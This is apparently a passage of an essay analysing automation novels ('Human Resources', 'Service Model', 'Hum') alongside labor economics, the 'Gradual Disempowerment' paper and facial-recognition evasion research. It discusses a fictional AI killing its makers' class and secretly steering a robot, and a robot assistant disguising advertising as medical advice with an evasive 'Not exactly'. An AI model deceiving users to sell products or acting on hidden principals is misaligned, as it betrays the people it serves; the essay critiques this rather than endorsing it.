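Tim presumably draws a salary, but he says he has nothing left to do. By contrast, the enslaved crew of the automated fishing ship in Nayler's *The Mountain in the Sea* are useful because they are cheap. As Tchaikovsky described it to Bishop, the ship keeps them for menial jobs that are not worth getting machines to do.

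Readers disagree about how bleak this is. A Cannonball Read (2025) reviewer finds the story intensely lonely and sees in it the horror of AI "operating precisely as designed". The reviewer also says that Tim is the only person we ever see, which overlooks Judith Pearson, though Tim is the only human who appears after she leaves. In Lord Samper Library's *Human Resources* (2025), the blogger is terrified by most of the story but chooses to find some optimism in the last lines, where a new workforce may be starting to define its relationship to people.

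That hope depends on whether the robots will pay attention to what Tim wants. He has already told them that he wants human company, and they responded by emptying the building. But he now has a stronger bargaining position than anyone the firm has ever employed. A commenter on Reactor's page reasonably asks why Tim can't watch the company from Cancún or Switzerland if all of it needs him to watch it. Tim could ask Selma that the next morning, and he could also ask her to hire somebody.

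### Robots explaining themselves to robots

The story's best joke is about the firm's annual meetings, which now go very smoothly. They work like this:

1. The trading software has a record of what it bought and sold.
2. Its communications software turns the record into the kind of language that reassures a human shareholder.
3. The shareholder has sent a robot, which turns the language back into data.
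4. That robot turns the data into human language again for its owner.

Only the last step reaches a person. The second and third steps cancel out, except for whatever is lost along the way. If the software made 4,000 trades and reports that it took a cautious view of copper, the shareholder's robot can't reconstruct the trades from that report.

Both sides are being fairly sensible, since the firm has to be ready for a shareholder who turns up in person and the shareholder's robot has to be ready for a firm that only makes speeches. But neither has instructions for what to do if the other is a robot. The robot stockbrokers sit at desks for the same reason, although they could trade just as well without them.

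Cannonball Read recalls a YouTube video in which two AI systems supposedly discovered that they were both computers and switched to code. This sounds like GibberLink, a February 2025 demonstration in which two AI agents on a phone call switched from English to electronic beeps. The agents switched because their developers had instructed them to do so if the other party was an AI. Holring and Baselard could have benefited from the same instruction.

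One advantage of making machines talk to each other in English is that a person can read and check what they said. But the firm in "Human Resources" has dismissed everyone except Tim, who was in the wrong department to do this.

### God's explanation of the collapse

"Human Resources" ends with the firm thriving. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that a dystopia needs a system with enough stability and authority to oppress people, so a story in which everything is falling apart usually isn't one. By that definition, Tim lives in something close to a dystopia, while Uncharles mostly walks through the remains of one. God supplies the link between these two worlds near the end of *Service Model*.

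According to a passage that readers have copied onto Goodreads, robots replaced everyone because they were cheaper, quicker and less likely to join a union. People still insisted that a person's value depends on production and that anybody idle is a parasite. The workers lost their jobs "with no steps to provide for them". Combined with God's account of its own killings, as SuperSummary reports it, the argument has seven steps.

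| Step | Does Tchaikovsky show it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Robots replaced nearly all human workers. | Yes, at Tim's firm and almost everywhere Uncharles goes |
| 2. People in power still judged others by what they produced. | Mostly asserted, though Tim's firm stops caring about people when it dismisses them |
| 3. Nobody provided for the people who had lost their work. | Asserted; the story doesn't follow Judith Pearson home |
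| 4. Society collapsed as a result. | The ruins are shown, the cause is asserted |
| 5. The justice program's makers built their harsh values into it. | Asserted by God |
| 6. The rich survivors were unproductive too. | Yes, in the case of Charles's master |
| 7. God therefore had them killed. | One killing is shown, the rest are asserted |

God is the main source for most of the claimed steps in the collapse, and it has an obvious interest in blaming its makers. The Wonk can't check God's account because the Library has ruined the records. Still, nothing in the book contradicts that account, and Tchaikovsky probably means readers to believe it.

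Step 4 is the weakest because it isn't clear why abandoning millions of people, though cruel, would bring down a society whose robots do all the work. The rich could have stayed in their manors indefinitely. Lost customers might be one reason, since people without wages can't buy much, but Holring and Baselard manages well with automated clients.

Another passage on Goodreads suggests that societies fell one after another while their neighbors looked on. An AI, presumably God, estimates that 45 percent of people didn't know about a neighbor's collapse or thought it was fake, 30 percent knew but didn't consider it their problem, and 20 percent cheered or made money from it. The last 5 percent helped to cause it and had influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Munro compares this to *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's imaginary history of the climate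 crisis, in which people know what is happening but can't stop it. The resemblance is loose, because by God's figures nearly half the people didn't know about the collapse or didn't believe it was real, and a quarter cheered, profited or helped to cause it.

Reviewers give other causes for the collapse. Dawn mentions floods, plagues and famines that killed millions while the rich shut themselves away with their robots, though it also says that in Tchaikovsky's view humanity can be destroyed without a great catastrophe. Library Journal says humans relied on robots so heavily that their world collapsed. Charles's master was that dependent, since he needed a valet to dress him. But if dependence had been fatal, the people with the most robots should have died first, and they seem to have outlasted nearly everyone until God reached them.

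The novel shows a better reason than any of these, which God apparently doesn't mention. Repairs at Central Services stopped over a single case because, according to SuperSummary, every official senior enough to approve it had been retired. Holring and Baselard saved money in the same way when it got rid of Mr. Goodenough. If enough organizations did this, each could keep working until it met a decision its machines were not allowed to make, and then stop. Dismissing the workers would then have directly damaged the machines' world as well as the workers.

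The novel's timing is also hard to fit together, and Horton finds its time span unconvincing. God's waiting room has not moved in decades, yet Charles's master was alive until the first chapter and had new articles to complain about every morning. This makes it difficult to tell how much God's killings hastened the collapse and how much they only finished off the survivors.

### A rule that condemns everybody

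God's makers expected people to earn their keep. In a society where most adults have jobs, only a minority break that rule, and the people who write it can feel sure they won't be among them. Once robots do all the work, everyone is idle and the rule condemns everyone. Even Tim, who still has a job, would have trouble defending himself.

Munro attributes the higher AIs' behavior to an unintended consequence of coding. The makers didn't intend to be executed, but the code seems to have contained the values they wanted, and they mistakenly assumed those values would only hurt other people. They might have argued that owning a company is productive, as many people who live on investments would. Either they never wrote that down or God ignored it, and the novel's critics don't say which.

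A line on Goodreads, apparently spoken by God, calls justice "a human-made thing that means what humans wish it to mean". This is a poor defense of the killings. If humans' wishes decide what justice means, God should have spared them, since they plainly wished to live. God had also hoped that the robots would develop their own society once the humans were gone. They went on standing in line instead, but the hope suggests that God wanted something from the killings besides applying a rule correctly.

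### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any machine rebelling or seizing power. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. People partly ensure this deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people, since companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper holds that this need may do more than voting to keep institutions decent, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

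In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. People can buy goods mainly because they can earn money. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human workers will lose business to companies that replace them, and people will lose their wages. Governments that can tax AI profits will have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. They also expect the losses to reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for more of it.

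Tim's firm fits this argument closely. None of its programs betrays anybody, profits are good, and one person is left in the building. The novel's robot armies also fit the argument. Kulveit and colleagues count a soldier's ability to refuse an order as one of the checks on a government, and the armies in *Service Model* bought robots to eliminate that ability.

Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Tchaikovsky about the remedy. God's explanation implies that society would have survived if somebody had provided for the displaced workers. They think that provision could leave people vulnerable in a new way. A government that supports its citizens out of AI profits doesn't need anything from the people who depend on it, and it could later withdraw its support. They compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can't influence, which is also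 how the residents of Tchaikovsky's Farm live.

Retired people are a partial counterexample, since most do no paid work and governments still take great care not to upset them. They vote, and they have working children who expect to retire one day. It is hard to know how much the vote would protect people if nobody worked.

The fiction is more hopeful about the machines than the paper is. Selma's firm needs a human, so it has a reason to look after one, as the paper's reasoning would predict. But it needs Tim only because its robots are built to deal with people. A rival firm whose software didn't need a person to deal with could save his salary and close the office. Tchaikovsky's machines also run down without people to direct them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy that thrives without us.

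### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that scenarios like this one leave out what people would do about it. He says the paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes the feedback that makes things worse but omits the feedback that would slow them down, so society slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He expects conflict to begin before the technology is ready, because people act on what they think is coming, and calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He also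 expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States.

This is persuasive about the early stages, but the claim that the paper ignores resistance is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers. The Hollywood writers had that advantage in 2023, but Judith Pearson doesn't. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. So a great deal depends on whether people resist while somebody still needs their work.

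The same objection applies to Tchaikovsky. His displaced workers must have numbered in the millions, yet in God's explanation, at least in the parts that readers quote, they do nothing but lose their livelihoods. In "Human Resources", Pearson makes a long list of reasonable demands and then leaves. Tim, the last employee, does force his way into the managing director's office, but finds it empty.

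## May Webb's work: training her replacement and selling her face

Tchaikovsky doesn't show how Judith Pearson supports herself after Tim Stock dismisses her. *Hum* starts at a similar point in May Webb's life. She has already lost her job, and a start-up is paying her to sit in an operating chair while a hum moves a needle toward her eye.

May Webb used to earn money by helping AI systems communicate, and now she has sold the use of her face. Her husband, Jem, does odd jobs he finds through an app.

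### Training the replacement

May was one of many people whose job was to make AI better at communicating, according to a line from the novel that Mond quotes. The hums now run on the systems she worked on, and her employer no longer needs her.

Real companies have hired people for this kind of work since before ChatGPT. In one common version, the worker reads two answers a language model gave to the same question and picks the better one. The developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second program to predict them. That program scores far more answers than any person could read, and the developers use the scores to train the language model to be more likely to give answers that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second program is a rough copy of the worker's judgment, and once it is accurate enough, the company needs her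 only for questions it can't handle.

Ho writes in *Face Value* that May was so good at her job that she made herself obsolete. This gives May too much of the blame. If she had been bad at the work, or had turned it down, the many other trainers would have trained the AI about as well without her. She would have lost the job anyway and earned less in the meantime. All the trainers together might have held out for a share of the profits, but May couldn't do that alone.

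In *Future Imperfect*, Waldman (2024) says that May unwittingly trained her replacement. May must have known she was training an AI, but perhaps she didn't expect that an AI with good enough judgment about language could take over the teaching as well.

A critic for The Listener finds May's old job "a little too on the nose" as a comment on the present, but it looks less contrived now that something very similar has happened to real people. In September 2025, a year after the book came out, Varsha Bansal reported in Wired that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs. They were employed through an outsourcing company, GlobalLogic, which had recruited many of them for their advanced degrees. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system to rate answers automatically. The workers had also been complaining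 about pay and conditions, so automation may not fully explain the job losses.

The same month, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 of the generalists who trained its chatbot, while planning to hire many more specialists. In October 2025, Bloomberg described a specialist project at OpenAI, which was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The aim was to automate the spreadsheet work that banks give their most junior staff.

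The bankers are in a better position than May, who trained a system that replaced her. They have already left the junior jobs they are helping to automate, so the people most likely to be harmed by their work are graduates who haven't been hired yet. That makes it easier to accept the $150.

May was paid for the work that trained her replacement, but companies used Phillips's own books to train AI without permission. Phillips told Ciabattari that she worries about people's labor making them obsolete, and mentioned an investigation by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who found four of her books among more than 180,000 used this way.

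### Who has lost work so far

Economists disagree about how many people are in May's position, partly because they have measured different things.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025). They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow millions of workers month by month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, they found a 13 percent relative decline in employment in the most exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

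The 13 percent figure is a decline relative to young workers in unexposed jobs, not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them. If a firm has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed ones, and the unexposed group grows to 110, a 13 percent relative decline leaves the exposed group at about 96. The firm might not have dismissed anybody, since four people could have left without being replaced.

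The method's main strength is that it compares workers inside the same firm. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would hurt young programmers with or without AI. But that should affect a firm's other young workers too, and the comparison removes the effects they share. It can't remove a shock that hit only the exposed jobs, such as a glut of new computer science graduates. The decline also began when few companies had done much with ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it.

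In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

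This fits the payroll study, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The figure of 1.5 million holds only if the old trend was sustainable, and we can't use a trend line to separate the effect of AI from that of high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom. The fall of 700,000 is a count, so it doesn't depend on the old trend, but it starts only five months after the release of ChatGPT.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had barely changed workers' earnings or hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the chatbots arrived. Users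 reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the results ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent.

The Danish records are unusually good, but they end in 2024, when AI could do much less of an accountant's or a programmer's job than it can now. The comparison is also mostly between people who have jobs, so it is poorly suited to finding graduates who never got one. All three results could be right, because AI may have done little to people already in exposed jobs by 2024 while making companies slower to hire new people.

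May doesn't fit this picture very well. She has an eight-year-old and a six-year-old, so she is probably older than the workers for whom the payroll study found losses, and her employer let her go rather than declining to hire her. Her closest real counterparts are still the people who rated answers for Google.

### Jem and the mousetraps

Jem used to be a photographer. He now empties mousetraps and cleans out closets, according to Waldman, and Mond adds that he kills rats and spiders for rich people. Kirkus Reviews notes that he gets the work through a gig app, so he presumably earns nothing between jobs.

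People still pay Jem to clear mousetraps in a city full of capable robots, probably because a hum's time is worth more elsewhere. A hum could handle the work, since one of them operates on May's eyelid. But suppose a hum earns its owner $200 an hour at dentistry and could clear the traps in four houses in that time. Sending it after mice would cost the owner $50 a house in lost dentistry income. If Jem can clear one house an hour, he will get the work as long as he charges less than $50 a house.

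Economists call this comparative advantage, and often cite it as a reason people will still have work when machines are better at everything. It can keep Jem employed, but it doesn't guarantee him a decent wage. If the owners buy so many hums that an hour of robot dentistry brings in only $40, a hum can clear traps for $10 a house, and Jem has to charge less than that. The Los Angeles Times' *In a treeless dystopia run by robots, glimmers of humanity and hope* describes the hums as being as numerous as people, which is bad for Jem's pay.

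To work through the app, he has to be available, travel across a hot city, and touch things other people would rather not touch. The work doesn't use his experience as a photographer, and he doesn't seem to be learning anything he could charge more for later, as a junior photographer or banker would.

### Ten months' salary for a face

The start-up works on adversarial technology, meaning tools that interfere with other people's surveillance. It pays May ten months of her old salary to be a test subject, sitting still for several hours while a hum makes tiny changes to her features.

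Phillips drew the sensations of this scene from her own life. She has alopecia, an autoimmune condition, and lost all her hair when she was eleven. At about thirteen she had eyebrows tattooed onto her face, and she told ElGenaidi, in *Helen Phillips on the Effects of Technology and AI*, that she remembered the needles close to her eyes. She added that numbing gels have improved a lot since then, though May's wears off before the hum has finished.

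Phillips's *Excerpt* (2024), a passage from the novel printed in Flaunt magazine, shows the end of the operation. May looks at herself on the screen in the hum's torso and can't say what is different. The changes are faint shifts of shading and shape, as if she had been photographed from a strange angle. The hum tells her that her face "will present an interesting challenge for the system." When she asks about her compensation, it has already been in her account for three minutes.

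May then has to spend some of the money on recovering. The hum sends two prescriptions to the pharmacy, one for pain and one against infection, and she wonders what they will cost, because she lost her prescription insurance along with her job. The arrangement is mean, since the start-up injured her face for its own research and could surely have provided the painkillers.

Jem calls the payment for May's operation "skin money". "Rent money," May answers angrily, adding groceries and dental bills. David Lewis quotes this exchange in his 2024 review of the novel for The Masters Review and says May almost persuades herself that the operation is an extension of Jem's gig work. Lewis disagrees, because the operation puts a price on her body. He sees an uneasy likeness to prostitution but thinks it would be lazy to stop there, and he asks whether skin money hasn't always been rent money.

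May has a point about gig work, since Jem's jobs also use up his body, and he risks a rat bite for much less than ten months' pay. But he can wash his hands and go home, whereas the change to May's face is permanent. She also can't make a living from it, because a start-up that has tested its method on her needs other faces next. She has again sold something that the buyer needs only once.

Leigh Haber says in the Los Angeles Times that money is May's sole reason for agreeing. Phillips told Ciabattari that May is also intrigued by the idea of being untrackable in a city where that is almost impossible. Both can be true if curiosity made the offer easier to accept. It is hard to believe that May would have had the operation without being paid.

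### How a camera recognizes a face

A recognition system first finds the face in a picture. It locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and uses them to adjust the face to a standard position and size. A neural network then converts the picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Its developers trained it on millions of photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To identify somebody, the system compares the new list with its stored lists.

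A system can compare two lists by measuring the distance between them. It subtracts each number from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the distance is below a threshold, the system reports a match. Many systems instead use a similarity score, which has to be above a threshold to count as a match.

Here is an invented example with only four numbers per face and a threshold of 1.0.

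| Picture | List of numbers | Distance from May's record | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May's stored record | 2.0, 5.0, 4.0, 7.0 | | |
| May before the operation | 2.1, 5.3, 3.8, 7.2 | 0.42 | Yes |
| May after the operation | 2.5, 5.6, 3.4, 7.5 | 1.10 | No |
| A stranger | 3.0, 5.4, 4.3, 6.8 | 1.14 | No |

The distance for May's new face is √(0.5² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = √1.22, or about 1.10, which puts her just outside the threshold. None of the four numbers has moved by more than 0.6, and a change of that size in only one of them would have left her well inside it. This is roughly what Phillips describes when May can't point to any single difference in the mirror.

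The camera operator could raise the threshold to 1.2. The system would then recognize May again, but it would also identify the stranger as May. Every recognition system has to trade missed matches against false ones, and a better network eases this trade-off by moving May's pictures closer together and the stranger's further from them.

The operator could also store May's new face under her name. Her next picture might then be only 0.2 from the new record, which would make the operation useless. This could happen very soon. Lewis describes a scene in which the hum at the pharmacy can't identify May after the operation, so she puts her hand on its torso and it reads her fingerprint. The hum thus identifies her while looking straight at her new face.

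### Whether the operation would work

Ciabattari explains that the hum alters the 68 coordinates of May's faceprint. The number is realistic, since a widely used scheme marks 68 points along the jaw, brows, eyes, nose and lips. But a faceprint made of coordinates is an old idea. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces the field from early systems that measured distances between landmarks to current ones that learn from the whole picture. A current system uses the landmarks mainly to straighten the face, so moving them slightly might not much change the list of numbers it uses to represent that face.

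Current systems are also very accurate. Kim and colleagues cite a US government test in which the best systems, matching border photographs against 12.4 million visa photographs, missed the right person 0.13 percent of the time. Most street cameras would produce worse pictures than those used in the test.

Cosmetic surgery is the nearest real equivalent to May's operation. *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery* (Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested AdaFace, a modern recognition model, on before-and-after photographs of 1,259 patients, collected from surgeons' Instagram accounts. The threshold was strict enough that only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would match by mistake. AdaFace matched 99.6 percent of the patients' pairs, and 99.5 percent in a group who had only nose surgery. Many of these changes are obvious to the human eye, while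 May's is not. In 2012, one of the same researchers had found that surgery badly reduced the accuracy of the recognition models of the time.

These surgeons were trying to make people look better, though, and had no reason to target whatever AdaFace relies on. A smaller change might be more effective if it were designed to confuse a network. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested that idea by using a computer to search for patterns of painted stripes and chevrons that would disrupt recognition. The patterns did well in simulation. When 20 volunteers wore them for 1,120 photographs, the patterns worked less well than predicted, and results were mixed against models with the newer transformer design. Anyone nearby would also have noticed the bold stripes across the volunteers' faces.

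More researchers have worked on altering photographs than on altering faces. They make small changes to a picture before its owner posts it, and often report that this defeats recognition more than 90 percent of the time. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most of the published tests they examined skip the step of straightening and cropping the face, which real systems perform. When they restored that step, one standard method lost 56 percent of its measured protection, while another lost only 7 percent. The tests also used thresholds taken from earlier papers, although a threshold suits only the setup it was chosen for. Protection can therefore survive realistic conditions, but a reported success rate of 90 percent is weak evidence that it will.

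Protection that works may not last either. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested photo protections against commercial recognition services from Amazon and Face++, and found that methods that once worked had become much weaker as the companies updated their systems. A user can protect the next photograph with a newer method, but May would need another operation.

The operation also has to work on every camera she passes in a day. Even if it made each camera miss her nine times out of ten, the chance that twenty cameras would all miss her is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, assuming their errors are independent. In practice the errors would overlap, because the cameras probably run the same software on the same face, so her chances are better than that. They still fall well short of the promise, which Ciabattari quotes, that she will be "close to invisible, as far as the system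 is concerned."

None of this proves the operation is impossible, and Phillips presents it as an experiment. But a barely visible change that hides someone from a whole city's cameras goes well beyond anything these researchers have achieved. If the start-up has managed it, the owners of the cameras will want to know how, and photographs of its test subjects would be excellent training data. Adam Harvey gave up his anti-recognition makeup for that reason. May would then be helping to train a machine for the second time, in this case to recognize people who have had the same operation.

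### Mond's complaint

Mond admires *Hum* but thinks it is really about the decline of the middle class. May is afraid of losing her home, running short of food and having officials judge her as a mother. He points out that working-class and poor people already face all of this, even without robots or a hotter climate. He adds wearily that most readers only pay attention when it happens to people with degrees.

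Much in the text supports him. May hopes the money will let the family keep the apartment, buy groceries, treat Lu's cavities and send Sy back to a specialist for help with his fine motor skills. Many families in the United States could have written that list in 2024. May also regards the clean water at the Botanical Garden as a luxury, and Lewis similarly remarks that a reviewer from Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the public supply, might know more about that than he does.

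Jem's work supports Mond too. The Listener's critic describes him as "reduced to" gig work as a cleaner, which is how the Webbs would see it. But someone else was emptying those traps before photographers needed the money. That person has presumably lost work to Jem or had to accept lower pay, and would also make a good subject for a novel.

Facial recognition has also done its worst damage to people unlike May. Phillips reminded Ciabattari of a Michigan man whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty match, a case Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020. The man, Robert Williams, is Black and from the Detroit area, and he was in the position of the stranger in the table. An accurate system would have helped him, whereas May is paid to evade recognition. Hill noted that studies had found the technology less accurate for groups other than white men.

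This is only a limited objection to the novel. Phillips is writing about a family's decline, and the Webbs behave as they do because they remember what they had. May spends much of her rent money on three nights in a garden partly because her family used to be able to afford treats. A mother who had always been poor might want the same holiday, but she wouldn't be trying to get back to an earlier life. When ElGenaidi asked whether the Webbs stood for the average American family, Phillips was wary of the word "average" and said she had been thinking of one specific woman.

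The size of the fee is harder to defend. If the start-up pays everyone what it pays May, a cleaner would earn perhaps two years' wages from the same operation, and the waiting room should be full of people who need the money even more than she does.

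## Hums that serve and sell

The hum that operates on May's face starts selling to her before she leaves the room. By then she has spent hours under its needle and begun to like the hum.

Hums can also work as pop psychotherapists, according to BookPage. The Los Angeles Times review describes them patiently giving advice on any problem, along with spoken prompts to buy whatever an algorithm expects to tempt the listener. Shelf Awareness describes their advertising as relentless. They also use their torsos to promote products, according to Doug Gordon, who interviewed Phillips for Wisconsin Public Radio. According to the Apple Books review on Simon & Schuster's listing, a hum usually pitches a product after a task such as filling a prescription or booking a flight, and it chooses the product from surveillance data.

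### From birdsong to boots

In the passage printed in Flaunt, at the end of the operation, May could ask the hum for therapy mode, which her friend Nova has tried and which costs less than a human therapist, but she asks for birdsong. The hum asks whether she wants tropical or forest. She chooses the Rocky Mountains, where she grew up, and live birdsong from almost two thousand miles away fills the room.

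The birdsong is exactly what May wanted, until the hum tells her that the northern part of the continent has lost three billion birds in fifty years. When May tells it to stop, it apologizes and explains that a wildlife society is sponsoring the stream. The sponsor is a charity and the message is presumably true, so this is about as harmless as advertising gets. Still, May learns about the sponsor only after the message has spoiled the birdsong.

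When the needle stops, the hum lays its cool fingers on May's sore forehead and wraps a scarf round the lower half of her face. It offers to have her two prescriptions delivered, and when she says she will pick them up, it offers again. The second offer might be welcome help for a woman with a raw face, but it is a sales pitch if somebody charges for the delivery, and May can't tell which it is from the hum's words.

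After confirming that May's payment has arrived, the hum mentions another face cream, with rosehip and cucumber, that "might be of help to you". May can no longer tell advice from selling, because the hum has just prescribed a cream for the same skin in the same voice, and "another" makes this one sound like part of the treatment. She asks whether the hum means another prescription. "Not exactly," it replies, then praises the cream's anti-aging properties and asks her to approve the transaction.

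The hum says "Not exactly" when the honest answer is no, which lets the cream keep a little of the surgeon's authority. It doesn't say whether anyone should put rosehip on skin that a needle has just pierced. May unfairly blames herself for missing the switch to advertising, which the hum didn't signal. The timing may be a coincidence, but the hum knows to the minute when May received ten months' salary and could easily have timed the pitch to follow it.

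After May refuses, the pitches get cruder. The hum tells her that hands give away a woman's age and offers a lotion for her age group, then suggests slouchy boots to go with her jeans. Ho calls the hums' advertisements "thinly veiled as helpful advice", which fits the lotion and the boots better than the cream, although the lotion does suit May's chapped hands. The hum seems slightly wounded when she turns it down, and her "No" becomes "No thank you", which she is still saying as the door closes. She digs out her phone to read a text from Jem and finds an advertisement for sweets.

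### Dishrags and the dose

Phillips got the idea for the novel from an advertisement for dishrags, which was uncanny because she had only thought about needing them. She told Gordon she wondered whether somebody had entered her mind or whether she had said it out loud.

A more ordinary explanation is that a shop with a record of her purchases could have worked out that she was due for more rags, since she hadn't bought any for a while. It could also have been a coincidence. If a person has one idle thought a day about something to buy, and the evening's ads have a 1 percent chance of matching it by accident, the chance of at least one match in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97 percent, and she would remember the match and forget the evenings without one.

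In Aaron Schwartz's *“Hum” asks what we can lose and what we can gain*, Phillips says that buying the rags implicated her. In the novel, a hum borrows the sociologist Kenneth Gould's remark that we are all villains because the system gives us only villainous options. The line in which the hum offers to remove the friction from May's life was especially important to Phillips. She finds such convenience addictive and worries about losing all friction, which she thinks people need to grow and become close to one another. A little friction would also have helped May in the operating room, where she would have known what the cream was if the hum had changed its voice for advertisements.

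Both senses of the title, machine noise and a lullaby, also apply in that room. Phillips described the hums to Gordon as relentless machines with something almost divine or comforting about them, and May gets the cool fingers and the hand lotion from the same hum within minutes.

The novel's epigraph comes from the physician and alchemist Paracelsus (1493–1541), who held that there is poison in everything and that "the dosage makes it either a poison or a remedy". In her Q&A with Simon & Schuster, Phillips asks how we might dose our technologies, our use of the planet and our children's independence. She told Gordon she had no clear answer, though she tries to take breaks from her email and phone.

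This is sensible advice about phones, but it works less well for hums. A patient can't choose how much advertising to hear when the hum decides what to say next. The amount also matters less when the problem is a conflict of interest, because a doctor who takes money to recommend even one useless cream a year makes every other recommendation a little suspect.

Phillips would like a better machine than the hum. She told Vidich that people find it very hard to live by their own ethical and philosophical principles, and she wondered what an AI would be like that could gather human wisdom and act on it. She considers this a fantasy, since algorithms so far have tended to bring out the worst in people. She added that a hum is also an instrument of advertising, so it is always tied to another agenda.

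### The principal-agent problem

May faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them, but the agent has different interests and the principal can't easily check the work. A homeowner who asks a roofer whether the roof needs replacing has this problem, because the roofer earns more by saying yes and the homeowner is unlikely to inspect the roof.

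A hum has at least two principals, the person it is helping and whoever profits from its sales. Their interests often coincide, as when May and the start-up both want her operation done well. They conflict over the cream. Suppose, using invented prices, that a $5 ointment would soothe her skin as well as the $40 cream, and that the cream's maker pays the hum's owner $10 for each sale. If the hum recommends the cream, the owner earns $10 and May spends $35 more than she needs to.

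May and the owner would both be better off if she paid the owner $15 for disinterested advice and then bought the ointment. She would spend $20 instead of $40, and the owner would make $15 instead of $10. Only the cream's maker would lose. This is the case for letting people pay to stop the ads, as they can in *Hum*. Phillips told Aaron Schwartz that hums can be very collaborative once somebody has paid.

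May, who is behind on the rent, needs $15 to stop a hum's advertising. She also has to trust that paying changes the hum's advice and doesn't just remove the obvious pitches. The hums' owner can charge more for silence if the advertising is unpleasant, so it has little reason to stop hums from telling women that their hands look old.

Uncharles mostly fails because his instructions are out of date or badly worded. At the manor he had one master and no reason to cheat him. A hum, by contrast, can understand a request perfectly and carry it out well while serving someone else's interests. If Uncharles had been better at guessing what people want, he would have left the traveling suit in the wardrobe, but the same skill would make a hum better at selling people things.

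The killing is the exception, since God was secretly using Charles's hands. Charles was then an extreme case of an agent with a hidden second principal, one that even Charles didn't know about. The hum presumably knows that it is selling, since it can tell a prescription from a cosmetic and pick a lotion to suit a customer's age. It is much less clear whether the hum feels wounded when the customer refuses, but appearing wounded would help sales either way.

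The purpose of May's operation is a worse problem for her than the cream. According to SuperSummary, when she later asks the start-up about reversing the operation, a hum tells her that it was never meant to help people resist surveillance. The researchers wanted to measure how quickly surveillance systems adapt to such methods, so her face was helping to train those systems. The surgeon worked carefully on May, but for people whose aims were close to the opposite of what she had supposed. She would not have learned this by turning off the ads.

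### Advertising in real chatbots

When *Hum* came out in 2024, ChatGPT had no advertisements. OpenAI began testing them on February 9, 2026, with U.S. adults on its free plan or Go, its cheapest subscription. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out OpenAI's advertising rules, and *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more detail. These rules differ from a hum's behavior on several points.

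| | The hum in the operating room | OpenAI's stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Label | None for the cream | Ads carry a "sponsored" label and sit apart from the answer |
| Effect on advice | The pitch sounds like advice | Ads do not influence answers |
| Health | Sells a cream straight after surgery | No ads near health, mental health or politics during the test |
| Choice of ad | Surveillance data | Topic of the chat, past chats and past responses to ads |
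| Avoiding ads | Pay | Pay for a higher plan, or accept fewer free messages a day |

OpenAI also says it gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not anybody's chats, and doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18. Under these rules, the rosehip cream would have needed a label and would probably not have appeared at all.

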